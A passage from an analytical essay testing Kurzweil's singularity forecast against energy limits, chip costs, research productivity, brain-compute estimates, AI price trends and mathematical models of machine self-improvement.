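| One kilogram, bits in atomic nuclei | at least 10²⁴-fold in speed | early 23rd century |
| Lloyd's bound for one kilogram | 5 × 10³⁵-fold in speed | late 23rd century |

Kurzweil told his 2007 audience that the limits of matter and energy are "not very limiting", which is true of Lloyd's bound but not of Landauer's. His condition for the singularity is a $1,000 computer that performs 10²⁶ computations per second. If that machine erased just one bit per computation, it would draw 280 kilowatts even at Landauer's limit, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost more than the machine after a day and a half. If it were built from the best transistors that Ho and colleagues think possible and did only 4-bit arithmetic, it would need about 21 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large power stations.

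Kurzweil projects that the world will be buying a trillion dollars' worth of such machines each year by then. At one erased bit per computation, a year's purchases would use at least 280 terawatts, while humanity's total energy use today is about 20. His lower milestone, a year's production equal to all human brains, would take around 340 gigawatts for 16-bit operations at the limit of present transistors, or about a tenth of the world's electricity.

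Computers could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in steps that lose none. Such reversible computers would recover most of the energy they use, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because reversible computing would require substantially redesigned devices. So the 2045 condition requires reversible computing, or something equally new, to go from theory to a mass-produced $1,000 product within nineteen years.

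### What it costs to make and power a chip

Under Moore's law, each new manufacturing process used to lower the cost per transistor almost automatically. A wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, cost somewhat more with each process but held about twice as many transistors. By 2023, according to HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs*, the most advanced processes typically no longer brought the usual savings, and fewer plants could use them.

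One limit on the trend is the price of chip plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to spend $65 billion on its first three plants in Arizona. In March 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion, for six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. Another limit is that new processes bring smaller gains in transistor density. TSMC says its newest process, which went into volume production in late 2025, has about 1.15 times the density of the one before. Each transistor therefore becomes more expensive if the price of a wafer rises by more than 15 percent. TSMC does not publish its prices, but figures that circulated in 2025 put a wafer at about $30,000, up from around $20,000, which would make each transistor about 30 percent more expensive.

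If that is right, falling transistor costs no longer drive price-performance at the leading edge, and the 49 percent annual improvement that Epoch AI measured has to come from design, though some could come from competition that reduces Nvidia's profit margin. A lower margin would help buyers only once, and even a 2.5-fold gain, the advantage of Google's best chip over the average, equals little more than two years of the trend.

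The cost of electricity limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its 2023 purchase price of $30,000. If the hardware were free and its efficiency improved by the full 200-fold, the same computation would cost about $15 in electricity instead of $33,000 in total, a gain of some 2,200-fold. At one doubling every 1.7 years from 2023, the trend would reach that ceiling around 2042, and in practice sooner, because hardware will still cost money. Replacing 16-bit with 4-bit arithmetic would raise the ceiling by up to sixteen times and delay the date by about seven years. Premise 3 can therefore hold on present technology for perhaps two decades, but the trillionfold gain needed for 2045 is out of reach.

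The supply of electricity is a more immediate problem than its price. If the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 were as efficient as an H100, they would draw around four gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of four nuclear reactors. Spending on chips rose sixteenfold in under three years, and the power needed by new chips grew about as fast. Another rise of that size would mean adding about 60 gigawatts every quarter. If Wright's law holds and prices fall because production grows, a power shortage that caps production would also slow the fall in price, even though it does not by itself make a chip worse value.

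### Eighteen times the research effort

The trend also has a cost that no price chart includes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their framework is a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

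If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate. Growth stayed about the same, so each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of what it was.

Nobody has a head count of chip researchers going back to 1971, so Bloom and colleagues estimated one from spending in a 2017 working paper. They added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided each year's total by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. As the output of that research, they used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which is Moore's two-year doubling expressed as a logarithmic rate. Research productivity, which is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and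 2014, halving about every ten years.

The 18-fold increase in research effort depends on whose research is counted. If each company's budget is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the increase is only 8-fold. A broader count gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that is misleading because Intel was a start-up in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Missing records from the early years would inflate the increase, so the economists looked for companies that have since disappeared. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If effective effort grows only as the three-quarter power of the number of researchers, the 18-fold increase shrinks to about 9-fold, which still implies a large decline in research productivity.

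A *Must-Read* commentary on the website of Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. Its writer points out that chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the early ones did, and a researcher today is far more productive by that measure. This is a fair point about the title, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it by suggesting that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been more accurate. But premise 3 claims exponential growth, so their measure is the right one for Kurzweil's argument.

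The finding fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns. By 2014 chip researchers had far better computers than in 1971, and the industry could pay for 18 times as many researchers. On Kurzweil's model, better tools and more spending should both have sped up progress, but chip density kept growing at the same rate. A defender can answer that without the better tools the industry would have needed far more than 18 times as many researchers. That may well be true, but the tools would still have offset only part of the growing difficulty.

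A trend that needs ever more research effort could slow if that effort stops growing. If research productivity falls because the easy ideas are found first, it depends on how dense chips already are, not on the date. In that case, twenty years of research at today's level of effort would raise density about 80-fold instead of a thousandfold. Density would keep growing, but each doubling would take longer than the last. To stay on the exponential until 2045, the industry would have to increase its effort nearly fourfold from today. A growing market could pay for that, but effort could not keep growing at this rate indefinitely, because the number of researchers would double every decade while the population hardly grows.

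Kurzweil answers that machines will do the research. If AI systems can take over the work of chip designers, research effort could grow as fast as companies can buy computers, and doubling it every ten years would be a modest target. This is plausible for design, which already happens largely in software. It is less clearly plausible for manufacturing, where researchers have to process real wafers and wait for the results, and where a good part of the budget goes on equipment instead of salaries. Kurzweil's argument was that cheap computation would produce intelligent machines, but this answer requires the machines to arrive in time to keep computation getting cheaper.

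## From cheap computation to machine intelligence

According to premise 4, cheap computation leads to machines of human and then greater intelligence. Kurzweil dates this step by estimating how much computation a human brain does, then using his price curve to find the year when $1,000 will buy that much. His timetable therefore depends on the brain's computing capacity, which nobody has measured directly.

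### How much a brain computes

In his 2001 essay Kurzweil multiplied three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps.

Kurzweil counts connections because he thinks most of the brain's calculation happens there. The *SingularityisNear Appendix* from his 2005 book halves his estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations per second but keeps the date at which $1,000 would buy that much computation, around 2023. Merkle also gets 10¹⁶ in *Brain limits*, but he assumes ten times as many connections, each working only ten times a second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's rate. The two totals agree because the larger number of connections nearly offsets the lower rate.

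Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of connections. He chose the retina because engineers understand its job well enough to write a program that does the same. In Merkle's version of the calculation, the optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries the result of about 100 additions that the retina repeats 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁰ additions per second. Moravec's own figure for the retina was a tenth of that. He multiplied it by about 100,000 to account for the size of the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The method assumes that a program could replace the rest of the brain as efficiently as it replaces the retina.

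Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to suffice, given the right software. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) cites a far wider range of published estimates, from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of 10¹⁹.

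Much of the spread in estimates of the brain's computing power comes from disagreement about what happens inside a neuron. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argues that neurons learn even when they do not fire, because the proteins inside them also process information, and that simple counts of connections therefore underestimate the brain's computation by several orders of magnitude. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thought.

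The table shows when $1,000 would buy each estimated level of computing power, assuming that it buys 10¹⁴ cps in 2026 and that this amount doubles every 1.7 years.

| Estimate of one brain | cps | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | about 2020 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2037 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2039 |
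| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 2043 |
| Median of published estimates | 10¹⁹ | 2054 |
| Highest published estimate | 10²⁵ | 2088 |

Each factor of ten in the estimate of required computing power shifts the predicted date by 5.6 years. Kendiukhov gets slightly under five, because he assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Kurzweil wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude would move his prediction by "a relatively small number of years". That is fair for an error of a factor of ten or a hundred, but not for the whole range of published estimates, which spreads the predicted dates over nearly seven decades.

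By his own 2001 estimate, Kurzweil's milestone for 2023 is running about sixteen years late, or a little over fourteen if adjusted for inflation since 2000. But he has also said that 10¹⁴ calculations per second would be enough to simulate the function of every brain region, and $1,000 now buys roughly that much.

### Why equal hardware does not mean equal ability

Companies can afford a computer as fast as the brain before its price falls to $1,000. About twenty H100s match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, and cost around half a million dollars at Epoch's 2025 price. The AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 have the combined speed of roughly a million brains by his estimate and 200 million by Moravec's. If matching the brain's speed were enough to produce human-level intelligence, thousands of companies would have owned a machine with it for years.

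A computer's speed limits how much it can calculate but doesn't determine what it can do. The same laptop can beat a grandmaster at chess or lose to a child, depending on the program. Human abilities also depend on more than a working brain, since someone who never hears or sees a language never learns one.

Counting the computation that goes into learning does not remove the problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A brain running at Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ cps would take 32 years to do as many. On his figures, training GPT-4 took about as much computation as an adult's brain has done by their early thirties, but the model's abilities were very different from an adult's. It could pass professional exams in several fields and still make counting mistakes that a ten-year-old would catch. Language models also learn from much more text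 than people do. A child hears something like 100 million words by adolescence, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words).

Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough, and his 2001 essay calls software "even more salient". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says many observers accept his hardware forecast and that the software is the controversial part. His demanding standard for "human level" includes artistic talent, creativity, moving about in the physical world and responding properly to emotion.

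### Copying the brain

Kurzweil's favourite way to get the software was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices, and record every neuron and connection and the concentration of every chemical messenger. He expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. Engineers would turn the scans into working models of each region and build machines on the same principles.

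Kurzweil thought this would happen in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data from scans were both doubling every year. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, working models are built soon after the data becomes available, so the ability to model the brain also grows exponentially. AI Impacts notes that he never compares this growth with the growth of hardware or says how many years it will take. If nobody knows how much understanding a human-level program needs, the date can't be predicted from the growth rate alone.

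Whole-brain maps have improved much more slowly than computing price-performance. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and of an adult fruit fly with about 140,000 neurons in 2024. That is nearly nine doublings in 38 years, or about one every four years. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, but at that pace a complete map of a human brain would arrive after 2100.

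### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding a natural system is harder than the last because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. AI programs of the time also tended to do one thing well and fail at anything else. Allen and Greaves expected people at the end of this century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

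Kurzweil answered in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He added that because the brain repeats the same structures many times, researchers would not have to understand each of its hundred trillion connections. For software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

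The NESS (2010), a sceptics' website, had already objected to the genome argument, arguing that the genome starts the brain's development rather than containing a finished brain, and that this development also depends on the body and its surroundings. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop, for example, and the language areas need exposure to language. The consequences of a short description can also be very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but players have studied their consequences for centuries.

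The planning problem is better evidence because it shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips. But it was one well-defined problem, while Allen and Greaves were writing about a field in which nobody knew how to define the problem.

### What happened instead

Engineers got around the dispute by building AI systems with very little help from brain scans. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, networks with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network repeatedly guesses the next token of a text, and a program adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Developers then train it further on tasks with answers they can check, such as mathematics and programming. The artificial neurons in these networks are based on a crude model of real ones from the 1940s. Almost all these systems use the transformer, a design that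 came out of work on machine translation at Google in 2017.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also mentions this route, suggesting that large neural networks could be trained to learn from written documents. He expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. This describes well how companies now train language models, but he considered copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

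Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not supply the software quickly, but wrong that nobody could build the software without it. A complexity brake slows the growth of understanding, but developers have made language models far more capable without being able to explain in detail how these models arrive at their answers. Kurzweil's genome argument has also held up better than it might seem. The code that defines and trains a language model is short, though its design didn't come from the brain, and most of what the finished model can do comes from the data.

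### Where the training computation came from

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Cheaper computing explains only part of this growth. Training computation equals the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so logarithms can be used to compare how much each factor contributes. If price-performance grows 37 percent a year, its share of fivefold growth is log 1.37 / log 5, or 20 percent. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch measured for AI chips, the share is 25 percent.

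Higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Epoch has found that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Because computation grew fivefold a year while cost grew 3.5-fold, each dollar bought about 43 percent more computation every year, in the middle of the range above. Over five years at these rates, training computation grows about 3,100-fold, with cheaper computing contributing a factor of six and higher spending a factor of 525.

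Some of that extra money pays for longer runs. Training on the same chips for six months instead of three uses twice the computation. The split is also approximate because software can make fuller use of chips, which gives more computation per dollar even when the chips have not improved.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover both training and running the models. Since spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long, growth in training computation will eventually slow towards the rate at which chips improve.

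Cheap computing still matters despite its small share. A training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost between $15 billion and $1.1 trillion at 2005 prices, depending on which measured rate of price decline one uses. No company would have paid that for an experiment. Decades of falling prices made large training runs affordable, and most of the growth since then has come from companies deciding to pay for them.

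### Getting more from the same computation

Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other co-authors compared models across many tests and found somewhat larger yearly gains.

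In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated efficiency gains in running models, as opposed to training them. They looked at models that anyone can download, because competition among hosts should keep prices for these close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a gain of about threefold a year. At the other extreme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested in December 2025 that "catch-up" progress might be 60-fold a year. Catching up means matching what another model can already do, which is easier than getting there first. For instance, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one that somebody else has paid for.

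If better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, algorithms and computation together produce about a fifteenfold gain a year, and cheaper chips account for only 13 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil's price curve therefore describes one of the slower contributions to recent AI progress. If Scher's figure also applied at the frontier, the share from cheaper chips would be even smaller.

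### What a fixed ability costs

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It found that this cost had fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. One of its examples, cited in Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, shows a much steeper fall than the average. A score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $0.30 per question with an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna about a year and a half later, a 750-fold reduction.

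In the same report, the cost of AI fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, according to the Hindustan Times, and six times as fast as that of classical computing, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. A 13-fold yearly fall halves the cost of AI every 3.3 months, so the comparison implies a halving time of about 13 months for sequencing and 20 months for computing, which agrees with the long-run series for both.

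But three years of AI prices are hard to compare with decades of prices for the other technologies. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, notes that the computing series stops in 2001 and the AI series starts in 2023. During its four steepest years, the cost of sequencing halved every five months, and AI costs have fallen only about one and a half times as fast as that. The cost of a given level of AI performance also drops 66 percent a quarter when that level is new, but only 32 percent a quarter after two years. One explanation from the report, reported in Hindustan Times, is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking profits instead of cheaper production.

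Other researchers find slower declines. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, and found that the cost of a given score on leading models fell five- to tenfold a year. The rate depended heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied the approach of an official price index to 21,024 list prices he collected. He estimated each model's ability from its test scores and calculated how the price per token changed at constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models entered the market, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Leaving out six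 tests whose questions may have leaked into training data reduces the estimated decline to around 30 percent a year.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest route to a fixed test score | since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a test at a fixed score, leading models | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | list price per token at constant ability, whole market | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
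| Zhu | list price per token of the same model | 2025–2026 | 1.07-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Users who always switch to the cheapest adequate model save far more than typical list prices would indicate, while those who stay with one model save almost nothing. Zhu's figures also leave out discounts. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses pay per million tokens fell 41 percent from its peak in March 2026, while Zhu's list-price index was flat over much of the same period.

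A finished task can cost more even when the price per token falls, because reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. Zhu tried to measure the cost per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. He reported a result in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, and his data cover 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so he cannot test their 13-fold figure.

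On all of these estimates except Zhu's lowest, last year's abilities get cheaper at least roughly as fast as computation does, but the same is not true of new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test, regardless of the score, had stayed level or risen because the best models are larger and reason for longer. For some models, one run of a software-engineering test now costs thousands of dollars. Premise 4 requires machines to gain new abilities, and companies have been paying more each year to achieve that.

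### AI in late 2026 and the forecast for 2029

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2.

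These models do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch gave several of them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a November test of six models, including the newest two, in which none met the standard for an employee. The tasks come from one small research institute, so they are a narrow sample of work, but they require a model to find its own context and use several tools, which most tests do not.

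Reliability is part of the problem. In OpenAI's own results for a test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model that was right 91 percent of the time, with independent errors, would score about the same. That accuracy is impressive for a single question, but getting one figure in eleven wrong would be unacceptable in an accountant's work.

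How close Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is to being met depends on how one reads it. He defines it by the Turing test, and machines have already passed an easy version, which would make his forecast several years too cautious. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and say which was which. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, as the human 73 percent of the time. AI-generated images are also convincing enough that Americans now identify them only 54 percent of the time, Epoch AI finds, which is close to guessing.

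The stricter reading relies on Kurzweil's own account of what he meant. The rules of his 2029 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, require each of three judges to question each candidate for two hours. That gives a judge time to ask for sustained reasoning, return to earlier answers and look for slips that five minutes of small talk would not reveal. His 2001 definition of human ability goes beyond conversation to include moving through the physical world. No language model does that, and making tokens cheaper does not improve physical skill.

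The index can't be used to tell which reading is right, because it doesn't mark human-level performance. A rise of 14 points a year shows rapid progress but not how much remains, and forecasters disagree by decades. Companies now use AI in their own AI research, which could speed up progress. With three years to go, Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet with Kapor, since the bet requires only text conversation. It looks much less likely that a machine will match people at everything on his 2001 list by 2029.

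If the date proves right, it will be only partly because of his method. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing by 2023, but it did not by his original estimate of the brain's computing power. He also expected software to be copied from brain scans, which did not happen. Companies made up for the shortfall by increasing their spending on training 3.5-fold each year, which his calculation did not include.

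## Whether machines that improve machines produce a singularity

According to premise 5, if machines match people at intellectual work, whether in 2029 or some decades later, they will then speed up technology until change becomes a rupture. Falling computer prices can't cause that rupture on their own, because no date on an exponential curve stands out from any other. The growth rate rises only if better computers also shorten the wait for the next improvement.

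Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows how much this feedback changes. He writes V for computer speed and W for the world's knowledge, and assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by some factor, so V = e^W. He then compares three kinds of research:

- People do all of it at a steady pace: dW/dt = 1, so V = e^t, an ordinary exponential.
- Computers do all of it: dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0.
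- People keep working while computers contribute more and more: dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec considers the mixed case the most realistic, and for a long time its curve is almost the same as the plain exponential. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, the mixed curve is less than 1 percent above the exponential fourteen years before the singularity, about 55 percent above it three years before, and about nine times as high four months before. A century of smooth price data is therefore not evidence for or against a coming singularity.

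### Good's argument

The usual reason to expect this feedback is I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make.

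The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the one before, or how long it takes to build. If each new machine is only slightly better and takes a decade to build, there is no explosion. Vinge partly addressed this in 1993 by suggesting that machines would create more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale", though he gave no rate.

The answer may also depend on what the machines improve. Ord lists several possible feedback loops. AI could design better chips or processes for making them. It could make training the next model cheaper or more effective, adjust its own internal numbers, or rewrite the software around it that gives it tools. A new chip process takes years to develop, while an AI can rewrite its surrounding software in minutes.

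### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, quantified the chip loop. In Ord's simplified retelling, researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once computers do the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one. The next doublings take six months, three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

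Solomonoff's own version is slower, because he assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that somebody has to buy the machines. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community as 1. He wrote x for the computing power a dollar buys and R for the rate of spending. His two equations are:

- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows with spending times computing power per dollar;
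- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so the growth rate of computing power is proportional to the size of the community.

He set A to 0.1733, which gives the four-year halving when only humans do the work. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to c², so it reaches infinity at a finite date however small the spending. At R = 1, where a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over twenty-one.

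Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down as one approaches them. He expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in the eleven years of his middle case. Relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all came within a hundred years, and he suggested that a community 100 times as large might present people with that many novelties in a single year. Such rapid but finite change would already be a singularity in Kurzweil's sense.

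Solomonoff's hardware forecast was good. He thought that machines with the capacity of 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million by 2025. At the 2025 price of an H100, they cost about $26 million by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing capacity and about $5 billion by Kurzweil's, so his figure falls between the two. But his eleven years start only when each machine can do a computer scientist's job, and cheap hardware alone did not give machines that ability.

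### A floor of three months

The four-year version requires doublings that take a week, then a day, and eventually a microsecond. Real improvements take time, because they require training a model, running an experiment or building a factory. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three months.

| Months after computers take over | Every doubling takes two years | Doublings halve without limit | Doublings halve down to three months |
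|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 120 | 32 | – | about 540 million |

With the floor on doubling time, growth becomes an ordinary exponential after 45 months, so there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. Growth is still extremely fast, with a 540-million-fold gain in ten years, compared with 32-fold at the old pace. The height of the floor matters far more than whether the curve reaches infinity. If no doubling could take less than a year, the ten-year gain would be only 512-fold.

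Three months is probably too short for hardware, because the price-performance of AI chips has been doubling every 1.7 years and a manufacturer needs years to build a plant for a new process. It is less clearly too short for software, which developers can change without building a plant.

### How strongly progress has to feed back

In the economists' power-law equation, dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r measures how strongly the technology A feeds back into its own growth. When A doubles, its rate of growth is multiplied by 2^r. The next doubling must add twice as much to A, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

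| r | Each doubling takes | Growth | Infinite after, if the first doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | linear | never |
| ½ | 1.4 times as long | quadratic | never |
| 1 | equally long | exponential | never |
| 1.1 | 7 percent less time | hyperbolic | 30 years |
| 2 | half as long | hyperbolic | 4 years |

If the exponent is below 1, progress continues, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents approaching 1 from above. The singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1, but it still occurs. At r = 1.01, the example in the table would reach infinity after about 290 years.

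Economists also have a theory of what r depends on. In the version Ord describes, the growth of technology, A, is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is positive because good ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L equals the available computing power times A, which is now how efficiently the AI uses that power. With computing power held constant, r is 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, which means that each improvement speeds up research more by adding labour than it slows research down by using up easy ideas. Because A measures only the AI's efficiency in this version, the explosion is in the amount of research labour, and the researchers never become more intelligent.

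### The case Kurzweil preferred

The power law is only one possible form of feedback. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), growth is singular if f(A) stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A), which is the time A takes to reach infinity, is finite.

The rule dA/dt = A log A narrowly fails to produce a singularity. Under this rule, the time needed to reach A grows as log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A grows only as a double exponential. Kurzweil defended this rule in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. According to Ord, he thought it more plausible than exponents above 1 because it avoids infinity, and he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

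Ord gives a case in which the rule might hold, where AI researchers learn a little from each other. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their number, A, total progress is proportional to A log A. But the rule is fragile. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back, and a small amount of duplicated research would push growth below even the double exponential. If the power law and A log A were the only possibilities, growth faster than exponential but short of singular would be a mathematical curiosity.

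### Ord's result: rounds that take time

Ord argued in August 2026 that it is the normal case. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI that became 0.001 percent better could use the gain at once. Real systems improve in rounds, with developers finishing one model and then using it to help build the next.

If A₀ is the ability of the first system and Aₙ is ability after n rounds of improvement, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), where f(Aₙ) is the amount added in a round, which depends on the current level. Because each round adds a finite amount, ability remains finite after any finite number of rounds, however fast it grows. The rule f(A) = A², which gives a singularity in continuous time, gives only double-exponential growth in the number of rounds.

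To reach infinity by a certain date, the process has to complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, Tₙ. If no round can take less than some fixed time, even a second, infinitely many rounds take forever. Generation times therefore have to shrink toward zero, and fast enough that their sum is finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months, don't shrink fast enough. Their sum grows without limit, and only about 12,000 of them fit in a decade. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, infinitely many rounds take two years in total.

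Ord's theorem combines this with a second requirement. Growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total (he calls this the Zeno condition);
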